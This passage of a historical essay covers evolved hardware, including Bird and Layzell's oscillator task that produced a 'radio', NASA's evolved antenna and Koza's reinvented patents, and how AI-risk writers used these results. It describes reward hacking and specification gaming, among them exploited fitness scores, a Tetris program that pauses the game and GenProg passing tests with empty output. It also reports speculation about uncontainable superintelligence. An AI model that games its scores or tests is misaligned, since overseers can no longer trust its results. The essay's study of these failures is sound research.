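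Whitley's team was still trying to recreate the tone detector when it published those results. The following year, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reported that another group had evolved a tone discriminator on an iCE40 by mapping the structure of Thompson's chip onto the newer one. Their set-up could also load over 130 times more circuits per second than earlier approaches. Their success makes it unlikely that Thompson's result depended on some peculiarity of his test chip, although the new circuit may time the tones differently.

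*Evolution in Materio*, a paper on using the physics of materials for computation, reports a similar result outside FPGAs. Its experiment was loosely based on Thompson's and used tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz. The score was the percentage of output samples on the correct side of a 0.1-volt threshold. Some attempts failed, but at least one produced a working discriminator. Thompson's early attempts with a threshold had all failed, so his finer measure of success may be necessary only for some materials and tasks.

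Researchers have also begun to use evolved, unclocked circuits for other purposes. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) describes networks of logic gates on a Xilinx Zynq FPGA that produce analogue-like signals lasting nanoseconds. The researchers evolve these circuits because gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, does not work on them. Preparing a new FPGA configuration in the usual way can take hours or days, so a large evolutionary run on one chip could take years. The researchers cut the run to between hours and days by changing the gates while the chip is running. However, the same digital input can produce slightly different signals on the same chip.

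## An evolved radio, a space antenna and reinvented patents, 1996 to 2006

Paul Layzell, who analysed the tone detector with Adrian Thompson, also built a circuit board on which a search could wire real transistors together. In 2002 he and Jon Bird, of the University of Sussex, reported that some circuits evolved on the board had passed a test for oscillators by picking up radio signals from nearby computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others later used this result in arguments about artificial minds. In the same period, a NASA team evolved an antenna that flew in space. John Koza's group at Stanford University evolved circuits that matched patented inventions, showing how often a search arrives at something engineers had already thought of.

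### An oscillator without capacitors

The board, which Layzell called the Evolvable Motherboard, is a triangular grid of electronic switches into which researchers plug whatever components they want to study (Bird and Layzell, 2002, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*). It has about 1,500 switches, according to *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues). The genotype determines which switches are on, and a computer can set them all in under a millisecond. Each switch also acts as a small resistor with a little capacitance and inductance, so the switches can affect how a circuit behaves.

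Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output alternates steadily. Engineers usually set the timing with a resistor and a capacitor. Lower frequencies need larger values, and large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so manufacturers generally add them outside it at extra cost. Layzell gave the search ten transistors and no capacitors.

This is a hard task for a search to start on. Loops of logic gates tend to oscillate anyway, but a network of transistors does so only under precise electrical conditions, which random wiring almost never produces. Layzell confirmed this in preliminary experiments that rewarded only the frequency and size of an oscillation. He then changed the score to reward any output, even noise:

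fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average size of the output, f is its average frequency, f_target is 25 kHz and k is a constant. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over two milliseconds. A steady 20 kHz signal scores 80 per cent of the frequency term's maximum. If its lowest reading were half its highest, it would score 40 per cent. Below 60 Hz, a circuit scored only a. Bird and Layzell chose that limit so that the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity would not count as oscillation, so they had foreseen one way that an outside signal could raise a circuit's score.

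Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency, with an output of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their targets. They could not work out exactly how the circuits oscillated. A typical one did not use beating, the method in Thompson's simulated oscillator. Replacing its transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 per cent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the board did not oscillate. They thought the switches almost certainly mattered, but could probe only the switches' connections, not their internal circuitry.

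### How some circuits became receivers

Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. Their outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, which stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The rule that rewarded noise had helped amplifiers spread through the population.

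To receive radio in this way, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current from it. The copper tracks on the board served as the aerial, and they led to a turned-off switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. Bird and Layzell confirmed the input's sensitivity by holding a hand near the board. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or touched something earthed. This test supports the explanation, but they do not report switching off the PCs to see whether the signal disappeared, and they say only that "it seems" the circuits had amplified radio signals.

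The circuits could not decode a broadcast, and Bird and Layzell put "radio" in quotation marks. They described several circuits without giving a count, whereas Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a single circuit that "cheated" and wired itself into a radio. Layzell told the magazine that he felt "a mixture of respect and humor", as when a child solves a problem in an original way.

Other parts of the surroundings besides radio signals also affected the circuits. In earlier experiments, some worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because current reached ground through the instrument. Layzell checked this by simulating the oscilloscope as a resistor, and the simulated circuit worked. Some evolved oscillators ran until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When the researchers reloaded such a circuit, it worked whether the iron was on or off, but it failed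 if they set the switches in a different order. They suspected that the circuit depended on electrical charge left by the original sequence.

### An exploit and a discovery

The radio was an exploit of a known weakness in the oscillator task's scoring, which Layzell had accepted to get the search started. It earned a high score without generating a stable 25 kHz signal. The amplitude threshold that Bird and Layzell used to judge success would have excluded it.

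But the search also found that the board's tracks and an open switch could work together as a sensor, which the board's builder had not planned. Bird and Layzell thought this was the more important result. They were interested in how animals acquire new senses, and compared the circuit to the bones of the mammalian middle ear, which descend from parts of the gills and jaw in fish. Evolution had reused structures that already served another purpose. In their view, only one earlier device had acquired a sensor in a similar way.

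The British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated an electrochemical device in 1958. He put platinum electrodes in a solution of ferrous sulphate and passed a limited current between them. Iron threads grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it stopped. Pask rewarded useful responses by increasing the current, which allowed more growth, but he did not specify the threads' form. In about half a day he trained one system to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, and he grew others that responded to magnetism or acidity. Pask's device had no population of competing genotypes, so it was not artificial evolution.

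Bird and Layzell argue that a device can build new sensors only if it exists in the physical world and its parts have no fixed function and respond to many kinds of influence. They consider it practically impossible to simulate the process, because a programmer has to decide beforehand which influences the simulation will include. A simulated animal could evolve to use a signal that its ancestors ignored, but only if the programmer had included that signal.

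This is a good argument about sensors. A simulation can also contain things its programmer did not intend, such as the programming error that propelled Karl Sims's twitching swimmers, but Bird and Layzell's circuits used real radio waves.

The radio is weak evidence that search finds devices no engineer could conceive, because an engineer would also choose an aerial and an amplifier for a receiver. It was unanticipated because the researchers had asked for an oscillator and got a receiver, which used tracks they had thought of only as wiring. Bird told Salon that he regarded the radio as an "intuition pump", Daniel Dennett's term for a vivid thought experiment that shapes how people think about a problem.

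### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission consisted of three satellites, each about half a metre across, designed to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic field. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, explain that the antennas had to send at 8,470 MHz and receive at about 7,209 MHz. They also had to give an adequate signal in every compass direction, at all angles between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical. Mission managers had hired a laboratory at New Mexico State University to design the antenna by conventional methods, and its engineers produced a quadrifilar helix, which has four coiled wires. The NASA team worked independently on an evolved alternative.

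The team decided that the antenna would have four identical wire arms, each turned 90 degrees from the next. The genotype was a short program for drawing one arm, with instructions like those children use to move a "turtle" around a screen. One instruction added a straight wire of a given length and thickness, and three others rotated the direction of drawing. Programs could also branch, which gave the arm side branches. The software then copied the arm into the other three quarters. The population had 200 members. A separate genetic algorithm, with a population of 50, evolved unbranched arms coded as coordinates.

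A simulator, the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, calculated how each antenna would perform. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, so simulating all of it would have taken too long. The team treated it as an infinite flat plate during evolution and checked the best designs on a plate of the right size and shape.

In the search with branching arms, the score was a product of three numbers, and lower was better:

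F = reflection × gain shortfall × points below the minimum

The reflection number is a ratio that measures how much of the signal bounces back where the antenna meets its cable. It would be 1 if nothing bounced back. The score added a penalty above certain values and stopped rewarding improvement below 1.1. For the receiving frequency, a ratio of 1.35 counted as 1.55, 1.2 stayed the same, and 1.05 counted as 1.1. The other two numbers started at 1 and rose with each direction in which the signal was too weak. The best possible score was therefore 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 × 1, or 1.21.

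To allow for manufacturing errors, the simulator tested each branching design several times with small random changes to the wires' angles and thickness, and scored it by its worst result. Thompson had proposed a similar remedy for circuits that suited only one chip. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

The team built the best branching antenna and tested it in a chamber that absorbs stray reflections. Its signal pattern met the requirements, but its measured reflection was slightly too high. The researchers attributed this to the test equipment and predicted that the reflection would fall within the limit once they corrected the problem.

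### What happened when the orbit changed

While NASA was testing the antenna for flight, the mission changed to a different launch vehicle and a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed some signal between 0 and 40 degrees from the vertical. Linden, Hornby and colleagues explain that the four-armed design could not provide this, because its symmetry leaves a gap in the signal directly overhead.

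The researchers switched to a single arm and ruled out branches, which had been hard to make accurately. They also changed the score to reward an even signal at each height above the horizon, since the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute. They evolved and built a new antenna, a single bent wire, in less than a month. It flew on the mission, which launched on 22 March 2006. Tech Briefs called the mission's evolved antennas the first computer-evolved hardware in outer space.

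Each satellite carried two antennas, one on top and one underneath, so the team measured pairs of them on a model of the spacecraft.

| Pair of antennas | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two conventional helices | 38% |
| One helix and one evolved antenna | 80% |
| Two evolved antennas | 93% |

These figures favour the evolved design, but the two antennas were designed for different goals. The contractor designed the helix for strong signals close to the horizon, which the managers listed as desirable. Lohn and colleagues say that the helix did not strictly meet the written requirement between 40 and 80 degrees, but that the managers accepted it. The comparison also does not show what the contractor could have done after the orbit changed.

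The team estimated that the first version of the evolved antenna took three person-months to develop, compared with five for the helix. The evolved antenna also needed no circuit to coordinate the phases of several wires. Salon reported that the design took ten hours on 35 computers, so most of the three person-months went to other work, such as setting up the search and building the prototype.

### Why engineers would not draw it

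Lohn and colleagues call their four-armed antenna "organic-looking" and say that expert designers would probably not have produced it. Engineers have no physical reason to avoid such a shape. A simulator can calculate the signal from any arrangement of wires, and the NASA team used one to score its candidates.

It is hard to work in the other direction, from a required signal to a shape. Lohn and colleagues say that designers use software to improve an antenna but have to start with a guess close to the final design. A familiar type such as the helix provides that guess. An irregularly bent wire belongs to no such family, and nobody has a simple rule for how moving one bend will change the signal in every direction. Linden and colleagues describe evolution as automating "cut-and-try engineering", with a computer testing millions of designs, far more than an engineer would. Jason Lohn, who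 headed the group at NASA, told Salon that antenna design was a "black art" learned through trial and error, and that designers never use the basic equations in practice.

The antenna is therefore a good example of a design outside engineering practice whose physics is understood. How far it departs from that practice depends partly on the coding. Lohn told Salon that his team gave the software as little knowledge of antennas as possible, but the researchers drew on past experience when they chose wires with four arms. For another NASA satellite system, they chose a standard type, the Yagi antenna, which has a row of crossing wires, and restricted the search to it. Linden and colleagues report that the search sized and spaced the wires well enough to exceed the specification, and that one design could do the work of two.

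### Koza's reinvented patents

The antenna team entered its work for an annual award for "human-competitive" results of evolutionary computation, as the entry by Lohn, Hornby and Linden records, and won gold in 2004. Koza and his colleagues had defined the term. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, applies it to any automatically produced result that meets at least one of eight criteria:

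- Somebody patented it in the past, or it improves on a patented invention, or it would qualify for a patent today.
- It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new.
- It equals or beats a result in an archive kept by an internationally recognised panel of experts.
- It deserves publication as a new scientific result, regardless of how it was produced.
- It equals or beats the latest human solution to a problem that people have solved better and better over a long period.
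- It equals or beats a result that counted as an achievement when somebody first discovered it.
- It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
- It holds its own in a regulated contest against people or programs written by people.

None of these criteria requires a design that people would not have thought of. A search can meet the first by exactly reproducing an old invention, as Koza's did several times.

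Genetic programming is a form of artificial evolution in which the genotypes are computer programs. To build a circuit, each program starts with something very simple, often a single wire, and adds components and connections. Koza used the components that engineers use, such as resistors, capacitors and transistors, and the kind of simulator they use to test designs. The programs determined the layout and the value of each component.

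One task was to evolve a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets slow electrical variations through and blocks fast ones. The best circuit in the random first generation had a single capacitor connecting the signal line to ground. It worked poorly, but it removed some of the fast variations. The best circuit of the run was a ladder with seven rungs. Each rung had a capacitor to ground and an inductor (a coil that resists fast changes in current) in the signal line. George Campbell had patented this design in 1917, and the evolved circuit infringed his patent.

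Koza explains that such runs begin with few working parts because random programs almost never combine several correctly. For example, a circuit with two capacitors and two inductors filters a signal only if all four are in suitable places and have suitable values. A single capacitor can improve a circuit enough for selection to favor it. This also suggests why the search reached Campbell's ladder, which can be built one rung at a time.

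Controllers followed the same pattern. In one run, the first generation's best controller compared a delayed copy of the desired value with the machine's actual output and acted on the difference, or error. The final controller also used how fast the error was changing and how fast that rate was changing, and it infringed a patent that Harry Jones obtained in 1942.

### How often the search copied people

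Koza lists 76 human-competitive results from many research groups, of which 31 relate to patents. Twenty-nine of those matched the function of an existing patent, and two were inventions new enough to patent. Koza says that most of the 29 did not infringe the existing patent. He supports this with two sets of six problems, one based on circuits patented in 2000 and 2001 and the other on lens systems patented between 1940 and 2000. In each set, only one evolved design infringed the patent.

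Some of the other ten used the same scientific principle as the inventor but arranged the parts differently enough to fall outside the patent. Others did not resemble the inventor's solution. Koza's explanation is that a specification usually has many solutions and a patent describes only one, which the search does not favor over the rest.

The one-in-six rate is not a general measure of how often search matches engineers' designs, because the two sets contain only 12 of the 29 results and leave out the Campbell and Jones cases. Patent law is also a poor test of similarity, since a small difference can be enough for a design to avoid infringement. The search was also given each problem, and in each case an inventor had already shown that the specification was worth meeting and that the available parts could meet it.

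The two new inventions are more impressive, because nobody had solved those problems in the same way. Both concern controllers, which keep a machine close to a desired setting. One was a set of rules for tuning a common type of controller, and the other was a group of controllers with different structures. According to Koza, they outperformed controllers tuned by two widely used sets of rules. His team filed for a patent in 2002 and received it in 2005.

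Such results took a lot of computing. Koza compares the five computer systems his group used over 15 years by their speed in quadrillions (10¹⁵) of processor cycles per day.

| System | Years | Quadrillion cycles per day | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LISP workstation | 1987–1994 | 0.00216 | 0 |
| 64 linked processors | 1994–1997 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 64 faster processors | 1995–2000 | 0.44 | 12 |
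| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 1,000 Pentium II computers | 2000–2002 | 30.0 | 12 |

In most of these projects, simulating candidate designs took up most of the computer time. The run that led to the patent lasted 28.8 days on the largest system. Koza sees a progression from toy problems to reinventing old patents, then recent patents, and finally to new inventions, with each step made possible by more computing. Over those years the group also improved its methods and chose harder problems, so the table doesn't show how much of the progress came from faster machines and how much from better technique.

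### Where the strange designs came from

The three searches differed in what they could use. Koza's circuits used standard components, simulated in the standard way, and his results were often the most familiar. The antenna team kept the standard physics but allowed arbitrary bends, and obtained a shape that designers would not have drawn. Layzell's circuits could use the board, the instruments and anything else in the room that affected them. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit Thompson's argument that design rules keep engineers within a small part of the design space. They also fit Koza's observation that engineers can read the results when the search describes designs the way engineers do.

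Koza's results count against the strongest form of the claim, that search generally produces designs people would not think of. Given ordinary parts and an ordinary specification, search sometimes produced exactly what a person had invented decades earlier. It also produced alternatives the inventor had not used, a more modest kind of novelty.

Of these cases, Layzell's ten successful oscillators are the best evidence for a design that people could not understand, although the radio attracted more attention. Bird and Layzell could give a plausible account of the radio, but they could not explain how the oscillators kept time. Lohn told Salon that one school of engineers accepts a black box that does its job, while the other needs to understand what is inside, and he thought his methods could not help the second. But even an engineer who accepted a black box would have trouble manufacturing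 Layzell's oscillators, because a new set of transistors could change the frequency by almost a third.

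## How the results were used in arguments about artificial minds before 2018

Writers before 2018 used these experiments to support two claims about artificial intelligence. Some warned that a system built to maximise a score will do so in ways its makers did not foresee. Others argued that minds produced by search would be unlike ours or beyond our understanding. An exploit is good evidence for the warning even if everyone can see how it works, but the claim about minds requires evidence of designs that people can't understand or would never think of. Several writers used the same circuit to support both claims.

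The experimenters compared evolved circuits with the habits of engineers. Thompson wrote that evolution could explore "beyond the scope of conventional design methods", and Bird and Layzell used almost the same phrase. In later essays and online discussions, writers often compared the circuits with the limits of the human mind, which was a stronger claim.

### Researchers and reporters, 1994 to 1998

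Karl Sims ended his first 1994 paper on virtual creatures by suggesting that a control system that one day produced "intelligent" behaviour might tend to be "a complex mess beyond our understanding". He thought artificial evolution might offer a practical way to create such a system, because it does not require anyone to design or understand its products. His argument started from the suspicion that intelligence is messy, rather than from the oddness of the creatures he had evolved.

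He warned in a different part of the paper that creatures would exploit errors in the simulator. He meant this as practical advice and did not connect it with intelligent machines. He called letting the creatures find the errors a "lazy and often amusing" way to debug a program.

Davidson wrote in 1997 that Thompson's experiments had inspired "serious speculation" that technology might evolve well beyond human understanding. Pierre Marchal, a Swiss researcher who was willing to use circuits nobody understood, told him there was a "real possibility" that machines would evolve in ways beyond human reasoning. Marchal was not worried, because he thought humanity could destroy itself far more easily with bombs than with "these alien technologies". If an evolved design had a fault, engineers could add a constraint to the fitness test and evolve a better one. This remedy depends on somebody noticing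 the fault, as Sims did when he saw creatures falling over and then repaired his scoring rules.

The evidence behind this speculation was one small circuit that Thompson could not yet explain. Davidson's article also described Julian Miller and Peter Thomson at Napier University in Edinburgh, who were evolving arithmetic units, such as a multiplier, from lists of logic gates. They hoped that evolution would teach them new design tricks, which it could do only if people understood the results.

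*Evolving A Conscious Machine*, Taubes's report for Discover magazine, contains the fullest discussion of minds from this period. It describes a lunch near the University of Sussex with Thompson and Inman Harvey, who had just written a textbook chapter on evolving robot consciousness. Harvey argued that people decide what is conscious from past experience and prejudice. Someone crossing a road will give a tumbling boulder more room than a car of the same size and speed, because they assume the car has a driver who wants to avoid them. In the same way, people believe in their own sense of self and extend that belief to other humans, since the mystery of the brain seems to leave room for it. They find it hard to extend the belief to a machine whose circuit diagram and program somebody can read.

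If an evolved robot appeared to act consciously, and its thought processes were as unfathomable as ours, people could not point to a diagram that explained its behaviour away. Harvey thought they would then be pushed much more easily into treating it as conscious. He saw little sense in asking whether such a machine was really conscious, since only its behaviour could be observed or tested.

The argument depends on Harvey's premise that nobody can analyse an evolved robot. Thompson and Layzell explained most of the tone detector in 1999, so the premise did not hold for long even in the case Taubes was reporting. A robot that seemed conscious because nobody understood it might stop seeming conscious once somebody worked out its circuits, although nothing in the robot had changed.

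Thompson did not make the same argument. "I don't think the work I'm doing says anything about it," he told Taubes, and he warned that extrapolating to humans leads into "philosophically dodgy areas". He wanted to know how evolution could help him explore new ways of computing.

Thompson's circuits depended on the conditions in which they evolved, so Taubes reasoned that artificial intellects evolved from billions or trillions of components would differ from one another as much as two people do, and would be just as inscrutable. He also imagined how consciousness might arise. Circuits for sifting information would come to anticipate events, then acquire a control system that asked what to do next, then distinguish themselves from the outside world, and finally talk to themselves. Each of these steps is conjecture, and the most advanced of Thompson's circuits in the article told the spoken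 words "stop" and "go" apart.

Harvey made the claim about alien minds more directly, saying that evolution finds many special-purpose tricks and that those of evolved machines might have very little in common with the ones humans acquired in their own evolution. But he said that evolution is no "swift magic", and that more components and connections would make the search take longer. Thompson thought that evolving a conscious machine might be possible, but that it would probably take an extremely long time and that nobody knew how to do it.

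Like later writers, Taubes exaggerates how fragile the circuits were, saying that they failed if the temperature changed by a few degrees or if they ran on another chip. He also reports Thompson saying that a human design would have needed 10 to 100 times as many logic elements, or a clock. That is a much bolder claim than the tentative one in Thompson's paper.

Another of his stories resembles the evolved radio that Bird and Layzell described a few years later. Some of Thompson's circuits had come to depend on the activity of the computer running the genetic algorithm, and one failed during a public demonstration when Thompson slightly changed the program.

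Science Frontiers (1998), summarizing another article by Taubes, says of the cells without normal wiring that "human engineers would never have tried this stratagem". This fairly describes engineering practice. But chip designers' failure to use electromagnetic coupling is weak evidence about what they could imagine, because they knew about it and avoided it as a nuisance, as Taubes explains in Discover.

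### The Extropians' mailing list, 1997 and 2001

In October 1997, Bostrom sent a message titled *Re: Genius dogs* to the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed how technology might transform human life. He considered whether an average person with a superfast computer could create intelligence by evolving a neural network, and wrote that the difficulty was the fitness function. Judging each network by hand would take too long, so the person would have to write a program that recognised intelligence. An IQ test such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern-completion puzzles, would not work, because a network would evolve to answer those particular questions "in an ad hoc manner" and could not solve other problems.

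Here Bostrom applies the warning about scores to intelligence. He reasons only from how selection works and names no experiment, but Axelrod's strategies, which exploited the weaknesses of their eight fixed opponents, support his argument.

In May 2001 the list discussed how to keep artificial intelligence under control. Sullivan (2001), in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, quotes an earlier message by Eugene Leitl, who thought that the gap between average and best possible performance was growing. Leitl admitted that he had few data, but noted that reconfigurable chips already seemed to produce "extremely compact, nonobvious solutions" with primitive evolutionary algorithms. He took the evolved circuits as a hint of how much more the same hardware could do, whether or not the results were strange.

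Sullivan called Thompson's chip "magical" and asked whether the result would look more normal if the chip were evolved under ordinary, varying conditions. Leitl (2001) replied that the effects were not weird, because very small and fast electronics have no sharp distinction between digital and analogue behaviour. He blamed the test for assuming that all chips are identical and run under the same conditions. He argued that the fitness function should have included temperature changes and a random choice of chip, but granted that leaving them out had taught people something interesting.

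If Leitl was right, some of the circuit's peculiarity came from Thompson's narrow test and would have disappeared under a broader one. Leitl remembered somebody asking Sullivan's question but didn't remember the answer. By then Thompson had published two papers on evolving robust circuits.

Sullivan also joked that an evolved artificial intelligence might resent its makers. It would have expected to be better than people, with understandable modules, plug-in senses, and the ability to merge memories from copies of itself. Instead it would be as badly organised as a human and unable to make backups, because it relied on physical quirks of its own chip. In the same exchange, Jim F. (2001) passed on a friend's reaction to Thompson's work: "Already! A machine that we understand as badly as we understand ourselves."

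Both remarks compare evolved machines with human beings. Sullivan's imagined machine is a tangle because evolution produced it, as it produced us. Taubes had made the same comparison when he predicted minds as inscrutable as people's. These writers expected evolved minds to be hard to understand, as ours are. The claim that evolved minds would be alien needs a further argument, such as Harvey's point that a machine's evolutionary history would have left it with different tricks from ours.

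### Popular accounts, 2004 and 2007

The most common version of the radio story appeared well before writers on AI risk used it. In 2004, Salon wrote that the circuit "had hacked the system by becoming a radio". The genetic algorithm only copied configurations that scored well, but the word "hacked" suggests that the circuit knew what its makers wanted and got around it.

Damn Interesting's 2007 article on the tone detector contains both claims that later writers would make. It warns that poorly defined criteria might lead a self-adapting system to explore dangerous options in pursuit of efficiency, and that a dormant "gene" might suddenly make a medical device or flight controller misbehave. It ends by suggesting that evolvable chips may reveal solutions that the human mind is "reluctant — or powerless — to conceive". Neither Thompson's paper nor Bird and Layzell's goes that far.

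The article is more careful about whether the search itself is intelligent. It calls the appearance of intelligence an illusion, because readers never see the vast majority of the designs, most of which were very bad. This caution applies to all the cases, since popular accounts describe only a few of the candidates that a run tests.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky argue from history

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether an artificial intelligence could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. No experiment in artificial evolution appears in its opening chapters. Hanson compares a self-improving artificial intelligence with Douglas Engelbart's team, which pioneered the computer mouse and hypertext and hoped to use its tools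 to build better tools. The team had a remarkable lead but never came close to dominating anything, and Hanson asks why a small group of artificial minds should do better.

Yudkowsky answers that much depends on how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further. He thinks this helps explain why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. He also thinks structural differences between competitors make it more likely that one will get far ahead. Human evolution is part of his evidence, but the debate is about speed and advantage, and neither side's argument depends on a design that people cannot understand.

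The volume also reprints *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report in which Yudkowsky discusses selection pressure on human ancestors and how a problem's difficulty for evolution relates to its difficulty for engineers. This is again an argument from natural evolution. It could at most show that blind selection can produce intelligence, and it provides little evidence about how an artificial mind would differ from a human one.

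In the debate, Yudkowsky explains that "unFriendly" describes an artificial intelligence's terminal values, the goals it pursues for their own sake, and its final behavior. A mind far more powerful than any other could still be Friendly, and a person might fully understand how a machine works and still find its goals disastrous.

### *Superintelligence* and its readers

Bostrom returned to evolved circuits in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence Now!*, an essay about the book published by How We Get To Next, says that its opening chapters make "a passing reference" to Bird and Layzell's experiment. The LessWrong post *Surprising examples of non-human optimization* adds that Bostrom also describes an evolved frequency discriminator, and that the designs were very unorthodox. Neither account gives the conclusion Bostrom drew from the circuits, and the arguments the two writers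 based on them were their own.

How We Get To Next presents the radio as a warning that we may lose control of artificial minds. The essay assumes that people will probably need some kind of evolutionary algorithm to build a machine that thinks better than they do. They might not understand how the machine worked or what materials it used. They might also fail to contain it, since the radio used equipment in the room that Bird and Layzell had not considered part of its environment. A superintelligent machine might make similar use of a stock exchange or the internet.

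The essay also uses the circuit to extend the warning about scores to far more capable machines, which could be dangerous without being malicious. If people asked for an oscillator without stating the objective clearly enough, such a machine might turn the whole planet into a circuit for generating sine waves.

The retelling changes the experiment in ways that make the argument look stronger:

- It says that the circuit produced a reliable sine wave, more or less indistinguishable from that of an ordinary oscillator, when the radio's output was weak and unsteady.
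- It leaves out the runs that did produce oscillators.
- It says the search escaped "the boundaries of the simulation". There was no simulation to escape, because the circuits ran on a real board.

The essay also says that everyone will one day be like Bird and Layzell, "scratching our heads" over where the sine wave comes from. But Bird and Layzell had a plausible explanation for the radio. The successful oscillators, which they could not fully explain, would have suited the essay's argument better.

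The LessWrong post makes the stronger claim that search can find "much more alien solutions" that humans are "just not capable of conceiving", and predicts that such solutions will gradually make much of technology impossible for people to understand. Its three main examples are the pair of evolved circuits (it calls the oscillator an "oscilloscope"); an algorithm that learned to play Nintendo games; and Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that devised its own rules of thumb and found an unexpected way to win a strategy game.

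Of the three examples, only the circuits were hard to understand, and only in part. One trick of the game-playing algorithm was to have Mario defeat an enemy from below, which works if Mario is already falling when they collide. The programmer had not known about this quirk, but it can be explained in one sentence.

Another contributor to the thread had evolved three-dimensional crosswords seven or eight letters wide, at a rate of about one a minute. He estimated that there were about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible combinations of words, perhaps 10¹⁰⁰ of them consistent, and knew of no intelligent program that could construct such a crossword. If he was right, search was far better at the task than people or planned programs, but anyone could read and check the finished crossword. A search can therefore produce something that people could not make but can easily understand.

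One sceptic replied that many chips designed by optimising a simulation had performed poorly in practice. Some worked only because of the simulator's errors, and others worked on real hardware but were not robust enough to be useful. The evolved circuits in the post ran on real hardware throughout, so they did not depend on simulator errors. They did lack robustness, since the evolved oscillators changed frequency when Bird and Layzell replaced the transistors.

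### Lists of misbehaving systems, 2015 and 2016

In July 2015, Armstrong's LessWrong post *Examples of AI's behaving badly* collected cases to show how artificial intelligence might go wrong. The list includes no evolved circuits or digital organisms. One program paused Tetris so that it would never lose. A soccer robot was rewarded for touching the ball, so it stayed next to the ball and vibrated. In Eurisko, a worthless rule gained a high rating by finding the most valuable concepts and listing itself as their creator.

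Sims's creatures came up only in the comments. One reader quoted his published remark about creatures that fall over, then recalled that the early winners grew very tall and toppled "towards the target". The walking test had no target, so the reader may have been confusing it with the later contests, in which creatures competed for a cube.

Readers also checked some of the other stories. One traced a story about a computer game inventing its own super-weapons to an ordinary networking fault that involved no learning. Others could not find a source for a famous story about a neural network that was meant to recognise tanks but had learned to recognise the weather, and suspected that the story came from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

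The comments also describe people who behaved in much the same way. In one, a government scored bids for construction projects with a weight of 1 on price and 6 on the penalty a firm offered to pay for each day of delay. Most firms offered about 0.1 per cent, but one offered 2 per cent, which let it win despite charging an outrageous price. The commenter suspected that the firm planned to bribe the official who would decide whether to enforce the penalty.

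Examples like this support the warning about scores, because they show that the problem does not depend on how the competitor works. They also make it harder to treat an exploit as a sign of an alien mind. The firm found a gap between what the government measured and what it wanted, and nobody would call the firm's reasoning beyond human understanding.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a technical research agenda, cites the radio circuit in its section on reward hacking, in which a system obtains a high reward in an unintended way. It says that genetic algorithms can often produce "unexpected but formally correct solutions", such as a circuit that was meant to keep time but became a radio picking up emissions from a nearby PC. The paper also gives a hypothetical example of an agent that finds a memory error in its own reward function and uses it to get an extremely high reward. It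 suggests that reward hacking may be a deep and general problem that will become more common as systems and their surroundings grow more complex.

This account is short and mostly accurate. "Keep time" loosely describes an oscillator's job, and the radio was "formally correct" only by the fitness function, not by the threshold Bird and Layzell used to judge success. The radio is still a good example of reward hacking, and the paper does not use it to claim that artificial minds will be strange. One circuit can show that such exploits happen, but the prediction that they will become more common rests on the paper's other examples and its reasoning about complex systems.

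## The 2018 collection of surprises and the uses made of it

Researchers in artificial evolution used to share stories about odd results in talks and laboratory conversation, but most were never published. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons. Many scientists think an experimenter's surprise is too subjective for a paper. The odd result was often unrelated to the research question or got in the way of answering it. And by convention, papers report only the experiments that finally worked.

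Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic sent a call for stories of surprising results to the field's mailing lists. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they called a "greatest hits" collection, and made everyone behind a chosen submission a co-author. Most of the accounts therefore come from people who ran the experiments. A preprint appeared in March 2018, and the journal *Artificial Life* published the final version in 2020.

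Lehman and colleagues count an outcome as surprising if it differs significantly from what the experimenter expected from intuition, experience or theory. A program can surprise even the person who wrote it, because nobody can predict what many programs will do without running them. They adopt the definition that a result is creative if it is original and works. Neither definition requires a design to be hard to understand or beyond what an engineer could devise.

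The collection sorts its stories into four groups: scores that failed to capture what the experimenter wanted, bugs that a search exploited, solutions better than anyone expected, and resemblances to living things.

### Scores that rewarded the wrong thing

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving it, and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. People write such tests for programmers, who already know that a sorted list should contain the original numbers, and evidently no test checked that they were still there.

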